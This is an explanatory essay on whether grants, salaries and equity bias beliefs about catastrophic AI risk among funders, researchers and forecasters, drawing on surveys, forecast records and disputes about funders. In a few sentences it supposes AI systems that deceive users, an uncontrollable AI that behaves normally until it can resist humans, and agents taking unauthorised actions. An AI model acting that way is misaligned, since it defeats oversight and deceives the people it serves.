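The organizers of a prize competition choose the research question before anyone enters. For example, a fund for research on corrigibility, which means keeping AI systems open to correction, gives someone who thinks the topic is a distraction no reason to apply. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

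Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups, such as researchers who study AI's present-day harms. Their study therefore can't show whether AI safety is more conformist than other fields, which also have gatekeepers, fashions and prizes. They also studied institutions rather than following individuals over time, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind to win a grant.

A LessWrong post linking to the study drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't find the main point, the poster replied that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody answered the argument. That could mean that the community ignores outside criticism, or just that few people noticed the post.

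### The anonymous critics of 2023

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. Most of them worked on existential risk. They withheld their names because they thought open criticism could end their careers and cut off their access to the community and to future funding.

They distinguished "shallow" criticism, such as small technical corrections in the community's own language, from "deep" criticism of its leaders or basic assumptions. In their experience the community welcomed the first and resisted the second. They explained the resistance mainly by the way money reached people:

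1. Most work on existential risk had to get its money from a few funders connected with effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was by far the largest.
2. The funders and leading researchers knew one another well, so an applicant who admitted to an unorthodox view could expect other funders to hear of it.
3. Many applicants also depended on the community for their friends and sense of identity, so they had more than a grant to lose.
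4. The safest choice was therefore to drop any project that might look like deep criticism.

The critics believed that prominent funders were sincere when they invited people to be candid, but still didn't trust the invitation. Grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions, and some had dismissed scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned", which the critics took to mean loyal to a standard package of views. The critics had also heard of people whose superiors discouraged them from publishing deep criticism.

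Their best example came from a contest for criticism of effective altruism. One entrant, who used a pseudonym for fear of damage to their career, warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. The entry won nothing. Someone else eventually deleted a comment giving reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried after it received many downvotes. FTX collapsed soon afterwards. Most contest entries lose, so the result is poor evidence that the entrant was punished for the criticism, but the warning they were afraid to give under their own name turned out to be right.

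Readers can't check whether any of the anonymous critics had lost a grant, and the critics described their evidence about funding as "contextual". They had formed most of their complaints separately before discussing them, which makes it less likely that one aggrieved person had persuaded the others, but people with the same grievance tend to find each other. Their testimony is good evidence that some people in the field were afraid, but weaker evidence that funders had given them reason to be.

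The pressure they described could silence people on either side of the argument about AI. A researcher who thought estimates of extinction risk were mostly guesswork would have had to question the field's methods to say so, and one who thought the leading AI companies should close would have had to criticise friends of the funders.

### Did the largest funder avoid people who want AI stopped?

Some critics have accused Open Philanthropy of the second kind of bias. One wrote on LessWrong, before the organization changed its name, that it was reluctant to stop the companies endangering humanity or to fund anyone trying to. The critic pointed to friendships between its staff and Anthropic's and suggested these might be a bigger conflict of interest than money.

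Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, agreed there was a problem but gave a different cause. He thought Open Philanthropy was avoiding anyone who might embarrass its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who is active in the Democratic Party. This excluded policy groups with ties to the political right and people who said strange or controversial things. By his account, MIRI and Lightcone could no longer get its funding, and grantees could criticise OpenAI freely and mix praise of Anthropic with criticism, but saying that Anthropic should stop was slightly risky. He expected the funder never to state these conditions, but to reduce grants until recipients understood them.

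Habryka had a stake, since his own organisation was among those he listed. But a commenter who was more tolerant of political caution had similar complaints, saying that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several attempts to tell policymakers directly about the risk of losing control of AI. The commenter expected Open Philanthropy to reply that the people involved were too inexperienced and could do harm, and granted that it may sometimes have been right. Another participant gave a more mundane explanation, that the funder had only two people making technical safety grants and didn't fund much.

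Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance team, has answered several of these charges. He wrote that since 2010 he has thought that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose most of their power. He attributed his differences with Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly to how confident anyone can be about future technology, and much less to concern about respectability. He wanted people who share Yudkowsky's view to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", but he thought most practical progress had come from dozens of people working out of sight for years. A grantmaker who believes this could be very afraid of AI and still turn down a protest group.

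On party politics, Muehlhauser confirmed part of what Habryka had said. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but donors decide whether to pay for them. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said the restriction was much narrower than Habryka claimed and that his team regularly sent such projects to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available but good projects were scarce. Habryka replied that he knew of one or two projects that had found money elsewhere, and that the funder's involvement had, if anything, hindered them.

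Muehlhauser also posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised frontier AI companies. Habryka soon spotted a mistake, and Muehlhauser agreed that two journalists on the list worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The other examples show that some grantees felt able to criticise the companies, but not how many others held back, because the colleague was listing people who had spoken.

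Habryka thought, with a good deal of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could not get the funder's money if it applied again, and he wasn't confident that FAR.AI could get more for some of its work. The funder has since given both large grants, so either it changed or Habryka was too pessimistic. These grants are weak evidence of how the funder treats people who want AI development to stop, since Redwood's research is meant to help companies use AI systems they can't trust. An application from a competent protest group would be a better test, but funders rarely publish their rejections.

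Campaigners for a pause in AI development could also seek funding elsewhere. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum offered grants to people who could organise repeated protests or make popular videos calling for a pause.

People who warn about catastrophic AI risk also face pressure from their allies. Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, accused Yudkowsky of behaving in public in ways that "alienate and damage the reputation of the cause". In an interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she said his behaviour made it harder for her to work on AI safety in public. Shapira, who volunteers for her organisation, worried that members of the movement were starting to attack one another. Elmore and Yudkowsky both think AI development is extremely dangerous, but they disagree about his conduct and about whether his earlier plans for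 superintelligence took enough account of what the public wanted.

### What funders objected to in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced on 30 September 2026 that it was recommending a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. Three days later it withdrew the recommendation. According to Manifund, SFF said it had since learned of some of his public statements and found them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept an earlier, smaller grant that SFF had already paid.

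The statements don't seem to have been about AI risk. Wentworth responded five days later with an essay about kink and status in the rationalist community, the movement that grew up around LessWrong, and Shapira's episode discusses his case alongside an argument about a kink scene. SFF gave its reason in public, so other researchers could see that it wasn't punishing a technical opinion. But a researcher with controversial opinions on any subject might still conclude that a funder could count those opinions against an application.

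Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that administers SFF, has also set conditions on how people talk about AI. It won't work with anyone who spreads messages advocating violence. It is also reluctant to fund work that would "inflame and coarsen" the public debate, which is a much vaguer standard. Elmore, for instance, argues that people who develop AI at the leading companies should go to jail. That is a call for lawful punishment, not violence, but a grantmaker who wants a calmer debate might consider it inflammatory. The company hasn't said how it would judge such a case.

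The company's panel of nine outside organisations makes the guessing harder. At first the company told SFF's evaluators that the panel would vote on disputed grants and could veto them. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) corrects this, saying that the panel only advises. In it, the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility for the confusion. The company usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its own staff and the donors learn which organisation gave which opinion.

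Secrecy lets panel members speak freely, but it also prevents a rejected applicant from finding out whether a rival, or an organisation they had criticised, spoke against them. The company chose all nine members from organisations it trusted and had worked with or recommended for funding, so a cautious applicant has a reason not to annoy any established AI safety group. This pressure may grow at a time when strong warnings might be most useful, because the company expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes more "chaos".

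Organisations can penalise one another by denying access to their programmes as well as by withholding grants. In September 2026 Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister firm Alameda Research and had recently left prison. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reports that the Centre for Effective Altruism responded by refusing Manifund a platform in its programmes, including recruiting booths. Manifund's chief executive wondered publicly whether the hire could force Manifund to close.

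| Case | What drew the objection | What was withheld |
|---|---|---|
| SFF and John Wentworth | public statements, apparently unrelated to AI | the rest of a recommended grant |
| SFF's administrator and some 2026 applicants | possible harm from the work, including inflammatory messages | grants that evaluators had recommended |
| Good Ventures and some right-of-centre groups | the kind of political advocacy | its own money, though other donors could pay |
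| Centre for Effective Altruism and Manifund | hiring Caroline Ellison | a platform in its programmes |

None of the objectors in these cases complained that someone rated the danger of AI too high or too low. This is mildly reassuring, although Habryka argued that a funder with such an objection would keep it to itself.

### What a refusal teaches other applicants

A donor who thinks protests make regulation less likely can reasonably refuse to fund them, and SFF doesn't have to support a researcher whose statements it finds disturbing. But a refusal can also affect people who never applied. If a donor turns down a project because it seems unlikely to work, others learn what the donor wants to fund. If the donor instead drops a good project because of something its leader wrote on another subject, they learn that anything they publish may affect their own chances of funding.

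Whether researchers criticise a funder depends on how likely they think a penalty is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher living on a grant of $150,000 a year is considering publishing an essay that criticises the funder. If they believe the essay has a 20% chance of costing them next year's grant, the expected loss is $30,000. If the real chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1,500. The researcher acts on what they believe, so they may stay silent even if the funder almost never punishes critics.

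More funders would help, as long as they were independent of one another. If the researcher thought another funder would replace a lost grant half the time, the expected loss would fall from $30,000 to $15,000. The 2023 critics didn't expect to find a replacement, because they thought word would spread from one funder to the next.

Funders' assurances that they don't punish critics do little to correct such fears, since a funder that did punish critics would say the same. A grant to someone who has publicly attacked the funder is more convincing.

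### Critics who kept their funding or influence

Habryka had criticised Moskovitz by name, at length, on forums that the funder's staff read and answered. In 2026 Moskovitz still pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, the grant platform that Habryka announced, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. Manifund lists Habryka, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among its evaluators. A donor with a permanent blacklist of critics would be unlikely to do this. However, Habryka is unusually well connected, and a junior researcher who wrote the same things might not be treated the same way.

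People who want to restrict AI have also helped decide who gets SFF's money. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both help lead MIRI, among the evaluators. Shapira, the PauseAI volunteer, was an evaluator in 2026. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026), Shapira encouraged people to apply for funding to work on speed limits for AI training and a global off switch, even though Tallinn, who funds much of the round, is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

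Milder criticism seems common and fairly safe. Rob Reich, who sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy grew out of it, spoke to a FAR.AI audience about government AI safety institutes. He remarked that many of the AI safety groups near San Francisco had formal or informal ties to Open Philanthropy, and asked whether it also funded FAR.AI. FAR.AI published the exchange in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*.

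There is less evidence about people who think the danger is exaggerated. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that he wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover and that on balance he supported faster AI development, though he put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humanity at 15%. One critic called his openness noble but, in the same post, listed his views among the reasons for distrusting people in AI safety. Others argued at length about whether he cared about existential risk at all. He lost some trust by being candid, but Epoch kept its funding and is due to receive $68 million over three years. But people on all sides use Epoch's data, and a researcher who only wanted to argue that the risk was negligible might find it much harder to get a grant.

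Inside AI companies, by contrast, colleagues seem to discourage speaking about existential risk. The nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews on the subject with current and former employees, most of them former. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, attributes this mainly to cultural pressure on current staff, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He takes this as evidence against the theory that talk of extinction is marketing, because a company that wanted to spread such talk would encourage its employees to join in.

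### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety published a statement on 18 November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic set the price for its stock market listing the same day, and many nonprofits had begun to hope for donations from its newly rich employees. The statement's organisers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

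The Center for AI Safety is part of the field and organised this, so fear of losing donations has not silenced everyone in it. The centre sits on SFF's advisory panel, whose members had all previously received a funding recommendation from SFF's administrator or worked with it. It therefore had a relationship to protect with a fund whose main donor owns a large stake in Anthropic. But that donor also wants stricter limits on AI, so the centre may have thought the risk to that relationship was small.

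The best-known signers risked little by signing. Judea Pearl and Steven Pinker built their reputations at universities long before AI safety had much money, and neither needs a grant from Coefficient or SFF. Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, a grantmaker he co-founded with Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor. The signers also include accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and have their own reasons to dislike a company that asks for regulation.

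Tegmark and the Center for AI Safety therefore both have visible ties to SFF or its main donor. But three famous signers and the organising body are far too small a sample to show how many of the more than 1,000 signers depend on the field's main donors. A proper count would require checking every signer and employer against grant records such as Manifund's Trace database. It would also have to account for how much of each employer's budget comes from Coefficient, since 5% and 80% are very different degrees of dependence, and include people who were asked to sign and refused. The most informative cases would be staff at nonprofits that test Anthropic's models or expect donations from its employees in 2027, because they had the most to lose by signing.

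## Surveys and forecast records: do beliefs follow pay?

Surveys let people answer anonymously, so they are better than open letters at showing what people think when they have nothing to lose by speaking. In recent surveys, company researchers and academics report similar levels of worry about AI catastrophe. People who work on AI safety worry far more than either group, but a one-time survey can't show whether their jobs made them worried.

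### Beliefs by employer

The newest figures come from 59 leaders of the field, surveyed in February 2026 before an invitation-only meeting. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The published results don't break down the answers by employer. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas, so 25% may not be typical of everyone who works on AI safety.

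For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group in mid-2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Their response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named the problem of keeping AI under control. The question doesn't measure how many people take catastrophe seriously, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still name misinformation, which is already happening.

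In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about the same share of respondents in universities and in industry named existential risk. This counts against a large effect of pay, but the survey could have missed a small one. Only about 126 people gave that answer, and since 23% of the sample worked in industry or government, perhaps 29 of them worked there. A difference of one percentage point between employers could easily be chance.

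Some of the other answers fit the idea that people think well of whatever pays them. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none named environmental harm, compared with 2% of academics. But they were also more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%), concerns their employers are unlikely to encourage. Beliefs about the technology mattered more than the employer did. Existential risk or alignment was named by 5% of people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, was inevitable, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't.

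A larger gap appears in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report on 1,013 American experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so the academics weren't more suspicious of every institution. The gap could arise because a salary makes people trust their employer's industry, or because people who distrust companies avoid working for them. Pew had too few respondents from nonprofits to report their views.

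*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports safety researchers' answers separately. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
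| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field's percentages imply that the groups were tiny, with about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry stating their occupation. The differences between industry and academia could be due to chance. On the last statement, they are also the opposite of what we would expect if beliefs followed pay, since industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The safety researchers' answers to the first statement differ too much from the academics' to be due to chance. But most of these researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also paid for the survey, and they had probably applied because they were already worried.

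Field also gave each person a randomly chosen short text to read and found no clear change in their beliefs, even when the text was a vivid warning. But this is a weak test, because a few minutes of reading is much less exposure than years in a job.

### Two older surveys

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published machine-learning papers and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% among 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). These figures combine answers from respondents across all employers.

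The survey's funding drew criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the results leaned towards alarm, and noted that AI Impacts got part of its money from Open Philanthropy and other promoters of effective altruism. A survey designer who wanted a high number could get one through the wording of the questions. According to Fortune (2026), the typical answer in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 5% for extinction or a similar outcome from any AI advance, but 10% when the question specified that humans lost control. The second figure ought to be lower, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe. AI Impacts published both, which is evidence against a wish to hide the 5% figure, but the discrepancy suggests that these probabilities are too unstable to show a modest effect of pay.

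For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at particular organisations, and 44 replied. One question was how likely AI systems were to make the future drastically worse than it could have been by not doing what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was 80% among respondents from MIRI and 27.8% among those who named another employer.

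Only 27 people named an employer, and five worked at MIRI. The others included staff of Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose jobs also depended on donors' concern about the future. If such jobs alone produced very high estimates, the average outside MIRI would probably have been higher. MIRI's unusually pessimistic ideas, and the people those ideas attracted, seem to explain the high estimates of its staff better than its source of income does. Bensinger warned that respondents might have wanted to please a surveyor known to think the risk was high.

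None of these surveys asked people how much equity they held, so the nearest substitute is testimony from inside the companies. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that more senior staff at AI developers were generally more worried about extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if shares made people complacent, we would expect the opposite. But senior staff may be more worried for other reasons, since many joined because they feared AI and they see more of what unreleased models can do. Marks's account is also only one employee's impression, and people may describe their fears differently in an anonymous survey.

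### How beliefs can differ when nobody changes their mind

In an invented example, 1,000 researchers are looking for their first job. Two hundred are worried and put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, while the rest put it at 3%. Most of the worried researchers prefer nonprofits, and nearly all of the other 800 prefer companies.

| | Choose nonprofits | Choose companies |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers (30%) | 120 | 80 |
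| Other researchers (3%) | 40 | 760 |
| Average estimate | 23% | 6% |

A survey would find that nonprofit staff consider catastrophe about four times as likely as company staff do, even though every researcher still holds the view they had before they were hired.

The same averages could come from influence alone. If an employment agency had assigned the 1,000 people to jobs at random, both groups would have started with an average of 8.4%. Nonprofit staff could then have become more worried and company staff less so, until their averages reached 23% and 6%. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a survey taken only after people start work.

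Repeating the survey at the same employer doesn't solve the problem. If 40 of the 80 worried company researchers resign, the average among those who remain falls from 5.6% to 4.4%. The staff would seem to have become calmer only because some worried people left. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when many of its long-term risk staff left.

Self-selection can strongly affect survey results even when no money is involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The two surveys were more than two years apart and worded slightly differently, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

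### Following people as their stakes change

A better study would ask the same people for their estimates several times, and compare those who changed jobs with similar people who didn't:

effect of the move = change among people who moved − change among similar people who stayed

Imagine that 40 nonprofit researchers move to AI companies and their average estimate of catastrophic risk falls from 20% to 14%. Over the same period, the average among similar researchers who stay at nonprofits falls from 20% to 17% because of reassuring news. Three points of the movers' fall are due to the news and three to the move. The researchers would also need to be surveyed several times before moving, since someone who has already begun to worry less may look for a company job for that reason.

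Because a new job also brings new colleagues and information, a better test would compare people in the same company who have different amounts of money at stake. Anthropic's 2025 share sale, open only to staff with at least two years' service, allowed such a comparison. Employees with 25 months' service could sell some of their shares and those with 23 months could not, although the two groups probably did similar work and knew similar things. If the second group then became less worried about the danger, their shares would be a likely reason. Few people would have been that close to the cutoff, so a study would probably need to combine several sales or companies.

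An existing panel is partly suited to testing whether beliefs follow pay. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. Because the organisers survey the same people repeatedly, they can track changes in individual beliefs, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. If the organisers also recorded job changes, grants and shareholdings, the panel could become the best available test. But many members would have to change employers and trust the organisers with details of their finances.

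### What drug studies and experiments suggest

Medical researchers have had much more opportunity to study the influence of money. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

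The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did slightly better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. This suggests that a sponsor can influence a study through the choice of question, comparison or emphasis, without anyone faking data. An AI company or a worried donor could influence safety research in the same ways. A careful experiment on whether a model *can* deceive people may be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong idea of how often it does.

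The comparison with medicine is looser in other ways. A drug company nearly always wants the same answer, but an AI company may gain or lose from a frightening result, and its employees may have joined to find such results. Researchers also can't test human extinction in repeated trials and compare the results, as several teams can with a drug. The drug studies have a selection problem too, because companies may fund trials of the products they think are most likely to work. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the figure of 1.27 to AI research.

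Experiments can remove selection by giving people an interest at random. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had participants negotiate over a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They assigned each person to one side and paid them extra for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Participants on the motorcyclist's side predicted higher awards than those on the driver's side. When pairs learned their sides before reading the evidence, 28% failed to agree on a settlement, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Having a side seems to have changed how participants read the evidence, despite the reward for accuracy.

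The effect doesn't require money. Peter Schwardmann and colleagues (2022) studied debating competitions in which organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe more strongly in the side they had to argue, and their beliefs about relevant facts shifted too. This may be the closest analogy for people whose job is to warn about AI or to defend a company. But debaters have only minutes to prepare, while AI researchers have years to hear objections and discover mistakes, and far more to lose by changing their minds. The study shows that being assigned a side can bias sincere people, but it doesn't measure the bias in people who chose their side and then spent years on it.

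Babcock's result also suggests that a person who studied the arguments for catastrophe before taking a job should be less biased by that job than someone who first encountered those arguments at work. On this reasoning, the long records of Yudkowsky and the Mechanize founder do count in their favour.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something similar will arrive, and Taylor argued that people gain money and status by saying it will be soon. Investors prefer entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects, so a company that promises a breakthrough in five years raises more than one that promises it in 50. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it could simulate a human brain within ten years. The project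 received over €1 billion but never produced the simulation.

Taylor thought secrecy made the problem worse, because insiders could say they had good reasons for expecting AGI soon but couldn't reveal them without helping others build it. Someone who heard this argument from Taylor called it "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it.

One commenter objected that using the word "scam" equates motivated reasoning with lying. He added that most of the people he knew who thought AGI was near worked at nonprofits, that many of Taylor's other targets were professors, and that neither group was selling AI. This second objection is weaker than it looks because donors also prefer urgent problems. A nonprofit that expects a catastrophe in five years can ask for money now, but donors will probably tell one that expects it in 2090 to wait.

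Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich, even though many of these people wanted to slow the companies down. This could be true whether or not the forecasts were biased, since an accurate warning also attracts investors.

### What the forecast records show

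If financial incentives biased forecasts towards the near future, forecasts should usually predict progress too early, especially when they come from people who profit from excitement about AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found mostly the opposite. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Readers would have predicted progress well by allowing six to 18 months for what these leaders promised in six.

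Critics accused Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September models had reached 94%. Todd has some interest in showing that people like him were right, but the numbers are easy to check.

These results support part of Taylor's argument. Company leaders had the most to gain from optimism, were the most optimistic group, and erred in the direction of their interest. But they had access to unreleased models, and the secret evidence that Taylor distrusted seems to have been fairly good. Superforecasters had no obvious stake in AI and did worst, so a lack of financial interest was not enough to make forecasts accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had found that its experts expected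 far less progress than company leaders claimed, a gap that in 2025 would have looked like evidence of hype.

Other records are more mixed:

- In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 experts when AI would reach various milestones. By 2023 they had been too early on six and too late on six, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* adds that AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code.
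- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy centred on the 2050s for the arrival of AGI. That now looks about 20 years too late, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and Cotra had already moved the date to 2040 by 2022.
- The authors of the scenario *AI 2027* expected very fast progress. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, they calculate that progress on long coding tasks ran at 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error, or 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, while its valuation fell behind.
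- Forecasters expected AI to reach about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that scores ended up nearer 80%.

Cotra's report fits a simple version of the scam theory especially poorly, because it came from the field's largest funder, whose work would have looked more urgent if the report had forecast an earlier date. One reader suggested that social pressure there favoured later dates because they sounded respectable, but admitted that this is very hard to disprove. Taylor's theory is also very hard to disprove if its supporters can explain early forecasts by greed and late ones by caution.

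A period of rapid progress also makes anyone who always predicts early dates look more accurate. Someone who had predicted every year since 1970 that AGI would arrive within ten years would look much wiser in 2026 than in 1996, despite having learned nothing. Todd's comparison covers 18 unusually fast months, so it can't rule out a lasting bias towards early dates. But the comparison does make it much harder to argue that recent forecasts of rapid progress were mainly due to money.

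### Why good capability forecasts don't settle the danger

An estimate of catastrophe depends on two separate judgements, and the forecasting records mostly test only one of them:

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if it is built)

Suppose two researchers are both 90% sure that very powerful AI will exist by 2040, but one thinks it would then have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 1.8% and 45%. Even if every benchmark result showed that they were equally good at forecasting AI's abilities, this disagreement could remain. If a salary or a grant had biased either of them, the bias could be entirely in their estimate of how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe.

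Something similar happened in a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Yet participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the highest and lowest 5% of estimates and seven people who answered zero.

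Views about timing explain little of the disagreement inside the AI safety community either. Among the 59 leaders surveyed in February 2026, those who expected AGI sooner tended to think the risk was higher, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means timing views accounted for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes a similar distinction from a sceptical position. He grants that people who expected AI to improve very quickly were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. The lack of disruption so far is better evidence against forecasts of sudden prosperity than against forecasts of extinction, because an AI system that humans couldn't control might do little unusual until it had the means to resist them.

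Researchers could still test the second judgement indirectly by forecasting events that would lead up to a catastrophe. They could predict how often AI agents will take serious unauthorised actions over the next year, or whether a particular safety method will still work on the next generation of models. If people with large shareholdings repeatedly predicted fewer problems than occurred, and people living on safety grants repeatedly predicted more, that would be evidence of bias in both groups. So far, the published scores mostly cover forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and dates, where being paid to work on AI risk can push a forecast in the same direction as being paid to build AI.

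## The theory of grift, and what the funding booms of 2022 and 2026 show

Surveys can't detect people who only pretend to worry about AI, because someone who wants a safety grant will give the same answers as a believer. In May 2022, when effective altruists suddenly had far more money to give away, Ben Kuhn argued in an online essay that such pretenders were the biggest danger of the new wealth, worse than a bad public image or the effect of money on sincere people's judgement.

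### How Kuhn thinks grifters take over

1. Easy money attracts people who don't share the donors' aims and see the movement as a source of income.
2. These people put all their effort into gaining money and power. Sincere people spend most of their effort on the work, so they tend to lose the competition for both.
3. Grifters prefer colleagues who won't expose them. They help one another, push out people who might cause trouble, and control the information that reaches donors.
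4. Sincere people find this unpleasant and leave, so the grifters' share rises further.

Kuhn expected the share of grifters to end up close to 100% if nothing interrupted this process. He worried less about the lost money than about donors no longer knowing which projects were the good ones. If grifters took half the money, the movement would do half as much good, which he thought a fairly small loss when the best projects do many times more good than ordinary ones. A commenter on the essay thought a movement that was half grifters would achieve almost nothing, because even its honest members would have a false picture of the world.

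Kuhn took the mechanism from large companies, partly by way of *Moral Mazes*, a book about corporate managers. A friend had told him about a manager whose group seemed incompetent to almost everyone who dealt with it. Senior colleagues signed a memo opposing the manager's promotion. The company refused it that year but approved it in the next round, and Kuhn attributed the approval to misleading information from the manager and allies. This is a second-hand story about one company. Donors also have an advantage over executives because they can ask people outside a grantee's organisation about its work.

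### Grift, waste and fraud

Suppose a donor gives a researcher $60,000 to study whether AI systems deceive their users. If the experiment fails, the donor has wasted money, but the researcher has done nothing wrong. If the researcher would have done the same work for $40,000, the grant was generous. If the researcher reads too much into an ambiguous result because their career depends on AI being dangerous, that is motivated reasoning. The researcher is a grifter only if they never cared whether the study was useful and wanted only the money or a line on their CV.

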